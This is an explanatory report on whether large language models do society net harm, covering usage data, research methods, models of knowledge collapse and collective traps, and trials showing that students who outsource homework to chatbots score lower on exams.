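# Do large language models do society more harm than good? Evidence on education, attention, trust and inequality

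## What does it mean to say that language models help or harm society on balance?

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and produce writing or code. The best-known LLM product is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People use LLMs for schoolwork, office work and private matters. Researchers, teachers and governments disagree about whether society gains or loses from this use, and much of the disagreement concerns education, attention, trust and inequality.

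In training, a language model processes an enormous body of human writing and learns to estimate which words are likely to follow which. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an imperfect but surprisingly rich statistical picture of language, which the model uses to generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Human raters then score the model's answers, and developers use the scores to steer it towards answers that people find useful. The model can write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what it writes is false. Newer products also carry out tasks over time. Dots, an OpenAI product that reached paying users worldwide in early December 2026, follows up on business items and monitors household expenses (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

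Product design matters a good deal for the evidence on schools. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or the Chinese product Doubao, answers any request directly. A purpose-built tutor runs on the same kind of model, but its makers design or instruct it to teach, for example by giving a hint before an answer.

### Who uses LLMs, and for what

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). It had 900 million in late February, CTV News reported when OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion in July. The number of distinct people is probably lower. OpenAI counted logins and browser cookies, so someone with two accounts could appear twice, according to a footnote in its 2025 usage study cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). But the figure leaves out everyone who uses only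 a competing chatbot.

OpenAI sorts a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose and publishes the shares. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the global figures, in which 37.3% of use relates to work and 62.7% does not. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, makes up 28.8% of use, and writing 28.1%. Tutoring accounts for roughly a tenth of all messages, according to the summary in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. These figures understate business use because the dataset excludes company accounts and the coding product Codex (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026).

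Outside researchers have found a similar pattern using a different method. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal matters made up 55 to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users mainly express feelings or views grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more. The participants were paid online micro-workers, many of them students, so these figures describe that group better than they describe the four countries.

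The choice of sample matters a great deal. Of the Australian conversations that Ma and colleagues studied, 61.1% were work-related, close to the reverse of the global figure. Those conversations came from a public collection of chat logs, whose users had received free access in exchange for sharing what they typed. The user base also keeps changing. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in less developed countries.

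### What would count as harm

Each of the four disputed subjects is a channel, meaning a route by which LLMs may affect society. It is easy to mistake a change in any of them for a harm.

In education, language models do harm if people end up knowing less, or being able to do less, than they would have without them. The relevant measure is how well someone does a task without AI, because a student who hands in a better essay with a chatbot's help may have learned nothing from it.

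Attention here means both people's ability to focus and how they spend their time. Language models may make people worse at concentrating, persisting with a hard problem or thinking it through on their own. Chatbots and machine-made content may also take up hours that people would, on reflection, rather have spent on something else. The number of hours alone does not show whether people are worse off, since an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour of television.

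Trust is harder to score because losing some of it can be an improvement, as when someone stops believing a fraudulent website. Harm occurs when people's trust no longer matches the reliability of what they read, so that they believe more falsehoods or dismiss true reports because a machine might have made them. Institutions face a similar problem. A university that uses application essays to judge ability learns little from them once anyone can produce a good one in a minute.

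On inequality, harm means wider gaps in pay, skill or opportunity between people, groups or countries. These gaps can widen even when everyone gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates at an American college learned more when they could use AI, and that the gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admission-test scores. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the same result is a benefit for education and a harm for equality. Harms can also overlap. A student who learns less may later earn less, so an analyst who adds the lost learning to the lost pay counts part of the harm twice.

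### Compared with what?

The net effect of LLMs is the sum of their benefits and harms compared with what would have happened without them. A before-and-after comparison can give a different result because other things also change. Suppose average reading scores fall by four points during three years in which chatbots spread. If scores would have fallen by five points without chatbots, then chatbots raised them by one point.

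Nobody can observe the world without chatbots, so every estimate of their effect relies on a substitute for it, and the choice of substitute can determine the result. Contractor and Reyes point out that some trials compare AI with an active alternative, such as human tutoring, while others compare it with ordinary study. An AI tutor could be less effective than a human tutor and still greatly help a pupil who has no tutor.

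People who argue about LLMs often shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that LLMs cause some harm. A stronger claim is that they do more harm than good in a particular area, such as education. In an invented school of 100 students, chatbots lower the final exam scores of 30 students by five points each and raise the scores of the other 70 by three points each. The weakest claim is true of this school because some students did worse, but the stronger one is false because the gains total 210 points and the losses 150. If 50 students lost five points each and 50 gained three, the losses would total 250 points and the gains 150, so both claims would be true.

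Even then, harm would not necessarily exceed benefit overall. The same chatbots may save the students' parents hours of work each week, or help a grandparent understand a diagnosis. Totalling these effects requires putting exam points, hours and medical knowledge on one scale, and deciding how far a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another. Measurement can narrow the disagreement about the size of each effect, but how to weigh them is partly a moral question.

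### How researchers estimate an effect

The simplest evidence is a correlation. For example, a survey might find that students who use chatbots heavily get lower marks. The chatbots may have lowered the marks, but students who were already struggling may instead have turned to chatbots for help. A third factor, such as a job that leaves little time for study, may also have caused both the heavy use and the low marks.

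Comparing heavy and light users of chatbots can suggest a large harm where there is none. Suppose 100 struggling students would score 50 on a test, 100 strong students would score 80, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. If 80 of the struggling students and 20 of the strong ones are heavy users, the heavy users average 56 and the light users 74, an 18-point gap that chatbots did not cause. The same comparison can also hide a real harm. Suppose instead that 80 of the strong students and 20 of the struggling ones are heavy users, and that chatbots lower every heavy user's score by five points. Heavy users then average 69 and light users 56, so chatbots look helpful even though they hurt everyone who relied on them.

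A randomised trial deals with this by using chance to decide who gets a treatment. Each group then has a similar mix of struggling and strong students, so a later difference that is too big to be chance must come from the treatment. Contractor and Reyes ran such a trial with 211 undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI, and all of them then took a test without it. Those who had worked without AI averaged 56.3%, and those with access averaged about 63%, which is 6.7 percentage points higher.

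However, only about 68% of the students who were free to use AI did so. If access made no difference to the rest, the gain among users was about ten points (6.7 divided by 0.68). Studies of LLMs sometimes report the effect of access and sometimes the effect of use.

A gain of ten points on one test may be a bigger achievement than twenty on another, so researchers usually convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the SD was about 25 points, so the 6.7-point gain was 6.7 divided by 25, or 0.27 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A gain of 0.1 SD moves the same student to the 54th.

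The size of a gain in standard deviations (SD) depends on who took the test. A five-point gain is 0.2 SD in a mixed group with a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.5 SD in a selective group with a standard deviation of 10. The unit also doesn't reflect the length of the test. This test had five multiple-choice questions, so the average gain amounts to one more right answer for every three students.

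Many questions about society cannot be studied by random assignment. No government, for example, will make half its towns live without chatbots. In such cases researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Suppose the average score rises from 60 to 63 in schools that bring in a chatbot, and from 58 to 63 in schools that do not. The adopters improved by three points and the others by five, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is a loss of two points, even though the adopters' scores rose.

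That estimate holds only if the adopting schools would also have gained five points without chatbots. If they brought in chatbots because results had already begun to stall, the estimate wrongly attributes an older problem to the chatbots. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' results moved in parallel in earlier years. They also have to ask whether the comparison schools were free of chatbots, which is doubtful when pupils can use ChatGPT at home.

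Even a perfect trial compares people with and without access to LLMs inside a society that already has them. It can measure how using a chatbot affects a student, but not how exams, hiring or the news change when everybody has one. Much of the argument about trust and inequality is about these wider changes.

### The tool, the way people use it, and time

Some harms depend on how people use a chatbot. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, about half of the AI users mainly asked the chatbot to explain things, while about a third had it do the work for them. The students who asked for explanations still had their first-session test gains a week later. Those who had the chatbot draft their text handed in better essays that day, but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided. The students chose how to use the tool, so this comparison was not randomized, and those who asked for explanations may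 have been more eager to learn. Still, the difference makes it hard to speak of a single effect of chatbots on learning.

Other harms would follow from the technology however sensibly each person used it. If anyone can produce a polished letter without effort, readers can infer less from one about its writer, even when the writer did it all by hand. The source of a harm affects which remedies will work. Better product design or supervised exams may cure a harm that comes from habit, but will do little about one that comes from text being so easy to produce. Harms from habit still count toward the net effect, though. If most students in fact use chatbots to avoid practice, the lost practice counts even if there is a better way to use the same product.

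The measured effects also change over time. The test advantage in the trial shrank from 6.7 points to 5.1 after a week, so about three quarters of it lasted. Average essay quality barely changed while students had AI, but a week later, when they wrote without it, their essays came out better in style and relevance. A single measurement on the first day would have missed both changes. Even a week is very short compared with a school career, and people's use of AI changes over longer periods. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. An hour-long experiment may therefore be a poor guide to the effects on someone who has relied on a chatbot for years.

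### Where people stand

People who believe that LLMs bring a net benefit point to the time the models save and the help they give, often for free, to people who could not afford a tutor or adviser. OpenAI takes this view of its own product, and wrote in June 2026 that AI was "benefiting a large swath of humanity". Supporters generally accept that LLMs also do harm, but expect better products and habits to reduce it.

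Others think it is too early to tell. Farrell and colleagues liken LLMs to print, markets and bureaucracies, which changed societies for good and ill. People limited the damage by gradually building institutions such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance. If the comparison is sound, most of the institutions that will shape the effects of LLMs do not yet exist, four years after the release of ChatGPT.

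The argument that LLMs do net harm predates ChatGPT. The University of Michigan's *LLM Implications*, the summary of a 2022 report, granted that LLMs had "tremendous potential" to spread knowledge, but predicted that they would instead reinforce inequality and social fragmentation. Critics now also argue that LLMs reduce learning and weaken attention, and that the benefits to each user don't refute the case for net harm, because some of the harm falls on other people.

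## How could a tool that its users value do net harm?

The obvious objection to the case for net harm is that people choose to use LLMs. ChatGPT's users are free to stop, and economists usually treat such choices as evidence of benefit. If someone would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20, the $10 difference is their consumer surplus, the value they get beyond the price. By this measure, a product with so many willing users looks certain to do more good than harm.

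The measure works when users know what they are getting, bear the costs themselves, and would want the product whether or not other people had it. Critics argue that LLMs fail on each count. Put as strongly as possible, their argument runs as follows:

1. Using LLMs has costs, such as lost practice, that arrive later and that many users underestimate.
2. Using LLMs also has costs that fall on people who did not choose to use them.
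3. Some people use LLMs mainly because their rivals do, and would prefer that nobody had them.
4. Together these costs exceed the benefits that LLMs bring to users and to everyone else.
5. Schools, employers and social norms will not adapt soon enough to reverse that balance.

Conclusion: LLMs do society more harm than good.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. They explain how people could freely choose a tool that leaves them worse off, but all three could be true even if society gains a great deal from LLMs. The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is only partly empirical, since weighing gains against losses also takes moral judgement. Premise 5 is a forecast.

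### Costs that arrive later

A student who has a chatbot do an assignment gets a free evening, but the lost practice shows up months later, in an exam mark that also depends on many other things. Suppose she saves two hours on each of ten assignments and expects to need ten extra hours of revision to make up for it, so she expects to gain ten hours overall. If she in fact needs 30 extra hours, she loses ten hours overall, even though she was pleased with the chatbot every week of the term.

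The trial by Contractor and Reyes shows how immediate results can mislead users. A student who judged the chatbot by the essay it drafted would have overrated it, because that advantage had disappeared a week later.

However, accepting a later loss isn't always a mistake. Many people have let their mental arithmetic decline because they own a calculator, and don't regret it. To establish premise 1, critics need evidence that users lose more than they expected, which is harder to collect than evidence that they lose something. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which heavier use of AI erodes workers' skills and even rational adoption can lower productivity in the long run. But a worker who foresaw that decline might still accept it for the earlier gains. The case for harm is stronger if an employer takes those gains and the worker has weaker skills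 when later looking for a new job.

### Costs that fall on others

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the person making the choice. Exhaust fumes are the usual example. The most discussed externality of LLMs concerns knowledge that people used to share as a by-product of solving their own problems.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer gets a working system, but gains very little from posting a clear explanation of the fix on a site such as Stack Overflow, where it would help many later developers. An engineer who gets the fix from an AI system is just as well off, but the public explanation is never written. The paper cites earlier studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow as people turned to generative AI, and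 less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

AI systems that answer questions directly can also do harm by keeping visitors away from websites that depend on them for income. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that this can make information that is costly to produce unsustainable on the open web, even if the AI answers are accurate and users behave rationally. The loss would fall on future readers, who have no say in today's choices.

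### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues built a model to find out how far such a process could go. In each period a new group of people makes decisions that need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everybody, like a doctor's understanding of how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, like the symptoms of a particular patient. The model rests on four main assumptions:

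- Context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
- Effort spent on learning produces both kinds at once. The learner benefits from the context-specific part, while the general part goes into a common stock, where one person's contribution is too small to affect that person's own results.
- AI supplies context-specific advice but adds no general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

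Accurate AI advice improves each decision today but removes much of the reason to learn. As people learn less, they add less to shared knowledge, so the next group inherits less general knowledge. That makes context-specific learning less useful, so people put even less effort into it.

Let the common stock, X, be how precisely the community knows the general facts. If people add new general knowledge E in a period and the facts drift at rate D, the next period's stock X′ is given by 1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D. With X at 1 and D at 0.25, people must add one third in each period to keep the stock steady, since 1/(1 + ⅓) + 0.25 = 1. If AI leads them to add half as much, the stock falls to 0.90 after one period and would eventually settle at about 0.74 if effort fell no further. In the model, effort does fall further, so the stock does not settle there.

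Whether the decline ends in collapse depends mainly on how strongly people's effort responds to a weaker reward for learning, which economists call an elasticity. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66). Above 4, a community's knowledge slides towards zero once it drops below a tipping point. If the AI is accurate enough, that knowledge ends up at zero wherever it started. Below 4, the shared stock of knowledge does not collapse, though more accurate AI still shrinks it.

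In the model, more accurate AI advice can raise people's long-run welfare up to some point, and lowers it beyond that. Nobody has measured which side of that point any real society is on, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical.

Several conditions would weaken this result in the model. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less responsive because doctors must learn a certain amount whatever AI can do. Collapse is also harder to reach if people can pursue general knowledge separately from context-specific knowledge. For example, when a 10% cut in effort reduces contributions to the common stock by only about 5%, the critical elasticity doubles to 8. AI may also become good enough at gathering and spreading people's knowledge to outweigh their reduced effort. And if AI produces general knowledge itself,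 the stock no longer falls to zero, although it can still settle at a low level. AI systems already do this in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so the assumption that they add nothing is too strong there. It is more plausible for questions whose answers cannot be checked quickly.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for this assumption, and also because the whole result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the next. Real communities have older members who learned before the new tool arrived and can teach the young, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability. The objection is a good one for the next few decades, but it has less force later, when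 the older members will themselves have grown up with AI.

The model therefore supports premise 2 as a possibility. It shows that a society of sensible people can end up worse off even when each person gains from every use of an accurate tool, but it does not estimate how likely that is.

### When competition forces use

People may also use a tool because being the only one without it would put them at a disadvantage. For example, a teacher might grade two students, A and B, against each other on homework that each can either do themselves or give to a chatbot. A student who does the work gains learning worth 3 points, after subtracting the effort. A student who uses the chatbot learns nothing but saves time worth 1 point. The better homework earns a grade worth 6 points, and the chatbot's work is better than a student's own. If both students make the same choice, they tie and each gets 3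 of the 6 points.

| | B does the homework | B outsources it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the homework** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| **A outsources it** | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If student B does the homework, student A gets 7 points by outsourcing it to the chatbot and 6 by doing it. If B outsources, A gets 4 points by outsourcing and 3 by doing the work. A is better off outsourcing in both cases, and so is B. Both therefore outsource and get 4 points each, although they would have gotten 6 each if neither had used the chatbot. This is a collective trap, in which each person is better off using a product when others use it, but everyone would prefer that nobody did.

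Neither student is mistaken about the chatbot. Once B is outsourcing, A would give up to 1 point to keep access, because losing it means falling from 4 to 3. An economist who measured only this would record a benefit. But A would also give up to 2 points for a world where neither student had a chatbot.

The trap disappears if doing the homework is worth 5 points instead of 3. Both students would then do it, since each would get 8 points if both worked and only 7 by outsourcing while the other worked. Competition produces a trap only when the prize is large compared with what the students lose by not learning. We need the evidence on schools to tell how many students outsource their homework and what they lose by it.

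### The social media experiments

Economists have measured a trap of this kind for social media. In an experiment reported in *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a payment at random and offer it to students whose answers suggested they would accept it.

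Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok while their fellow students stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. When they heard that the other participants at their university would also get offers to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37. When asked about switching off the platform for all participants at the university, including themselves, users were willing to pay an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Including students who did not use the platforms raised these figures to $43 and $9.

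*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimated welfare effect of Instagram and TikTok turned negative once it included the harm to people who stay off the platforms. The usual measure of consumer surplus, which leaves out that harm, would have shown both platforms to be beneficial. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. By comparison, only 5% of participants preferred a world without a maps app, which has no social side.

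The evidence that a trap exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. All participants were college students, and a month's break on one campus is not the same as a world without TikTok. The answers about TikTok are also hard to reconcile. When money was involved, 60% of its users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

The closest equivalent for LLMs is *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, in which Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom what they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI product for their teenager. Parents were willing to pay far more when they thought more of the other teenagers used AI. This would be consistent with a fear that their child would fall behind, and Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues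 warn that competition can spread such tools even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban. However, some parents may have taken other families' use as a sign that the product works.

These results do not extend easily to LLM use as a whole. Parents thinking about grades and university places are in an unusually competitive situation. Much other chatbot use is closer to using a maps app, since someone who asks how to fix a tap does not put the neighbours at a disadvantage. To find out how common the trap is, researchers would need to ask office workers and other adult users the question they asked students about TikTok: how much would they pay, or need to be paid, for everyone around them, including themselves, to lose access?

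### The Brookings judgement on students

At least one large study has concluded that the risks of generative AI, the broader class of technology that includes LLMs, currently overshadow its benefits in the education of children under 18. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, published the study, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, in January 2026. Burns, Winthrop and colleagues drew on 505 participants in 50 countries, a review of more than 400 studies, and a Delphi panel (a structured poll of experts) with 21 members.

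Their main reason is that the risks and the benefits differ in kind. A child needs to be able to read, concentrate and work with a teacher to gain anything from a good AI tutor. If heavy use of AI damages those abilities, Brookings argues, it may also prevent the benefits. This is a stronger argument than a count of pros and cons, because a single harm could cancel several benefits. But it holds only if the damage is common and lasting, which is an empirical question.

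The method also affects how much weight the verdict deserves. The task force carried out what Brookings calls a premortem, in which a team imagines that a project has failed by some future year, such as 2035, and works backwards to the causes. This is a good way to find risks that enthusiasts overlook, but because it starts from failure, it is a poor way to compare risks with benefits.

William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report by Burns and colleagues for the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the same university. He praised its breadth but found that it does not weigh evidence systematically (Penuel, 2026, *NEPC Review*). The centre's summary, *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), adds that readers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the report, and that it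 gives no firm judgement on whether future benefits could outweigh the current risks.

Penuel's criticism matters because good evidence is scarce. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in schools found only 20 high-quality causal studies of learning. A review of 400 studies may therefore include very few that measured AI's effect on pupils' learning. The Brookings verdict is best read as the considered opinion of many well-placed people about where the dangers lie. It gives premise 4 some support for schoolchildren but little for adults.

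### Could schools, employers and norms adapt?

Defenders of LLMs can accept much of this and reply that societies adjust. Brookings itself describes the damage as fixable. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points to a long record of similar alarms about how earlier technologies would affect people's minds. That record is a better reason to doubt predictions of collapse than to expect no harm, since people may have avoided earlier harm by changing how they taught and worked.

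To undo a collective trap, adaptation has to change the incentives. Urging students A and B not to outsource their homework would do little good, because a student who complied alone would lose the 6-point grade to the other. Suppose instead that the school cuts the homework grade from 6 points to 2 and moves the rest to a supervised exam. If B does the homework, A now gets 4 by doing it too and 3 by outsourcing it. If B outsources, A gets 3 by working and 2 by outsourcing. Each student does better by working whatever the other does, so both do the homework without a ban. Groups can also agree on limits, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that college students are natural candidates for such agreements about social media.

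Users need early warning of harms that would otherwise show up late. A pupil who takes a short test without AI every few weeks finds out about lost skills while there is still time to recover them. Workplaces could similarly have trainees handle some cases unaided.

The loss of shared knowledge is harder to prevent, because no single school or firm gains much by doing so. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare. Chan proposes that AI companies pay publishers royalties to compensate for the visitors they lose. The Acemoglu model also implies a far more drastic policy, which the MIT Stone Center summarises as a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this remedy politically infeasible. It is hard to imagine a government ordering medical software to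 give less accurate advice to avert a danger that nobody has yet measured.

Adaptation also has drawbacks, which count toward the net effect. Supervised exams take up teachers' time and cannot test everything that a long project can. Someone also has to make the changes, and Penuel complained that the report didn't make clear who should carry out its 12 recommendations, although Brookings has also published a guide that lists who can act on them. How quickly schools adapt matters as much as how they adapt, because if they take ten years, a child who is ten today will have left before they finish.

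## Do students who use general chatbots for schoolwork learn less?

Teachers set homework, such as 20 equations to solve, so that students practise. A chatbot can give students the answers without that practice, but it can also explain a step where they would otherwise have given up. The effect on learning therefore depends on how students use chatbots when nobody is supervising them.

### Why practice produces learning

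To solve an exercise, a student has to recall a method, decide whether it fits the problem and carry it out. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a 2013 review by Dunlosky and colleagues, which found that practice testing, including homework exercises, improves results substantially more than spending the same time studying in other ways. Mistakes also show the student and the teacher what to go over again. Later lessons build on earlier ones, so a student who has practised factorising will get more out of a lesson on quadratic equations.

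Homework outsourcing means having a chatbot do an assignment that a teacher set as practice. The student may find the finished solution clear, but following a solution is much easier than producing one. According to research that Strömberg and colleagues cite, students also tend at first to mistake the effort of learning for a sign that they are learning less. They can therefore feel that they are making progress when a chatbot does their homework.

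### A trial in Turkish high schools

Bastani and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. About 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised maths in 90-minute sessions, each ending with a closed-book exam. The researchers randomly assigned students to practise with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, with a version that had safeguards, or without AI. The plain chatbot would solve a problem outright, while the version with safeguards gave hints designed by teachers.

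Both tools raised marks on the practice problems, by 48% for the plain chatbot and 127% for the version with safeguards. But in the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The group with safeguards did about as well as the group without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the plain-chatbot group had depended on the software to solve the problems and had not learned the underlying concepts well enough for the exam.

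Exam scores varied widely, so the loss looks smaller in standard deviations than as a percentage. Contractor and Reyes put it at 0.19 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The students did not think they had learned less. This is direct evidence that users underestimate harms that appear later, which is one premise of the case for net harm.

The trial made it unusually easy for students to outsource their work, because the researchers had loaded the practice questions into the system. At home, students have to find a tool and work out how to use it. They also have months to develop better habits or fall further behind, which a 90-minute session cannot show.

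### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues followed students for much longer. They obtained school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in a county in central China. The records cover up to 30 months and include monthly closed-book exams in every subject, weekly homework marks and the time each assignment took. They also include results from the Zhongkao, the high school entrance exam, and the Gaokao, the college entrance exam.

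In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80% used it, up from almost none in 2022. They chose their own tools, and the most popular were general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

The researchers used difference-in-differences. They grouped AI users by the month they started and measured how each group's scores had changed since just before then. They compared this with the change over the same period among students who had still not used AI by June 2025, and averaged the results. Before the users started, their scores had moved together with the non-users' scores and differed from them by only about 0.2%.

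The table gives the main estimates. It shows each score as a percentage of the average score of students who did not use AI, so a 20% loss means an average student drops from 100 to 80.

| Outcome | AI users measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per assignment | 6 to 10 months after starting | −19 minutes |
| Monthly exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% (1.4 SD) |
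| High-school entrance exam | All users in June 2025 | −7% |
| College entrance exam | All users in June 2025 | −7% |
| High-school entrance exam | Started at least two years earlier | −24% (1.5 SD) |
| College entrance exam | Started at least two years earlier | −18% (1.3 SD) |

Monthly exam scores fell for about six months and then levelled off. Entrance exam scores took two years to fall by the full amount, because those exams cover several years of work and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material beforehand. The losses of 24% and 18% therefore apply only to the earliest users.

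Monthly exam scores fell more among heavier users, by about 5% for students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and about 30% for those who reported five hours or more. The declines were also larger for younger students, boys and students with high earlier marks.

### Signs that students outsourced their homework

The homework platform recorded when each student opened an assignment and submitted the answers. Students without AI generally took at least 50 minutes, while more than half of the AI users took between 20 and 50. Strömberg and colleagues treat a time under 50 minutes as a sign of outsourcing, and under 45 as a sign of full outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes and 50% in under 45.

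These fast workers got very high homework marks, in line with chatbots' accuracy on similar questions, but very low exam marks. Students who had simply become more efficient should have done well on both. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, notes that the platform measures working time only indirectly. But taking breaks with the assignment open would make students seem slower, so breaks cannot explain why AI users seem so fast.

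The study time lost to outsourcing looks too small to explain the drop in exam scores. Outsourcing saved students 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their total study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues reply that students learn more from an hour of practice than from an hour of other study, that those who outsource weekend assignments probably outsource smaller tasks too, and that they get less out of lessons as a result. These explanations are reasonable, but the study does not measure how much each contributes.

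Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, takes the 50% figure to mean that half of these AI users had "essentially stopped doing their homework independently". That is a fair reading of the completion times. Riley also writes that overall student performance fell by 24% on the high-school entrance exam, but that figure applies only to students who had used AI for at least two years. About 78% of the students who sat an entrance exam used AI, and their scores fell by about 7% on average. The average across all students would therefore have fallen by about 5.5% (0.78 × 7).

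### How solid are the Chinese estimates?

By 2025, few students had never used AI. Those few may have had stricter parents or more self-discipline, and might have pulled ahead anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had similar marks and backgrounds beforehand. The estimate also stays at 20% when the comparison group includes students who started using AI later, counting only the months before they started.

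The data on family background are less reassuring than the data on marks. About three-quarters of households are recorded as earning less than 1,000 yuan a month (roughly $1,700 a year), in a county where annual output per person is close to $6,000. If those figures are wrong, similar recorded incomes are weak evidence that the families were alike.

Some event in a student's life might also cause both AI use and falling marks. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents migrating for work and leaving their children behind. Strömberg and colleagues found that only a handful of students who did not use AI saw their marks fall by 20% over six months, even in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI. Such events therefore cannot explain most of the loss, though Demombynes thinks they may explain a small part.

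Teachers write the monthly exams, and Henkel notes that the paper gives little information about their quality. But the estimated loss was about 23% on county-wide exams, where students at different schools answer the same questions, so differences between the schools' own exams do not explain the result.

In a single survey, students reported when they had first used AI, which was up to almost three years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in each app, but nobody checked whether they did. If students had given dates that were too late, their scores would seem to fall before they started using AI, and no such fall appears in the data. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly without changing its final size. However, a student might date their first use of AI to the term in which their marks fell, and the fall would then coincide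 with AI use whatever had caused it.

Some of the earliest reported start dates for AI use are hard to believe. For students five months into AI use, the estimated penalty shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. To check that later users were not just a different kind of student, Strömberg and colleagues followed one group that reported starting in October 2022. The penalty shrank in that group too, so they suggest that students or teachers are adapting. But few tools in October 2022 could have done a Chinese teenager's homework. ChatGPT, which is not officially available in mainland China, was released in November 2022, and Doubao launched in August 2023.

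Anyone with two years of AI use by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, when very few students in the county used it. Like the trend, the losses of 24% and 18% on the entrance exams therefore depend on these early start dates. The 16% estimate for June 2025 is easier to trust because it comes from students who started around January 2025, when capable free chatbots were spreading quickly.

A loss of 1.4 SD would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. Demombynes compares it with the gain of 0.31 SD in a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The loss is so large partly because it is measured on each student's average across seven to nine subjects. Many students are strong in one subject and weak in another, so averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject do. A loss that affects every subject at once is then large relative to that narrower spread.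 In maths alone, the loss was 0.84 SD, which would take the same student to about the 20th percentile.

Strömberg and colleagues describe the Chinese and Turkish results as similar, because maths scores fell by 22% in China and 17% in Turkey. In standard deviations, however, even a Chinese loss of 0.84 SD is more than four times the loss in the Turkish trial. Six months of outsourcing could well do more damage than a single session, but the Turkish result gives little support for a loss as large as the Chinese one.

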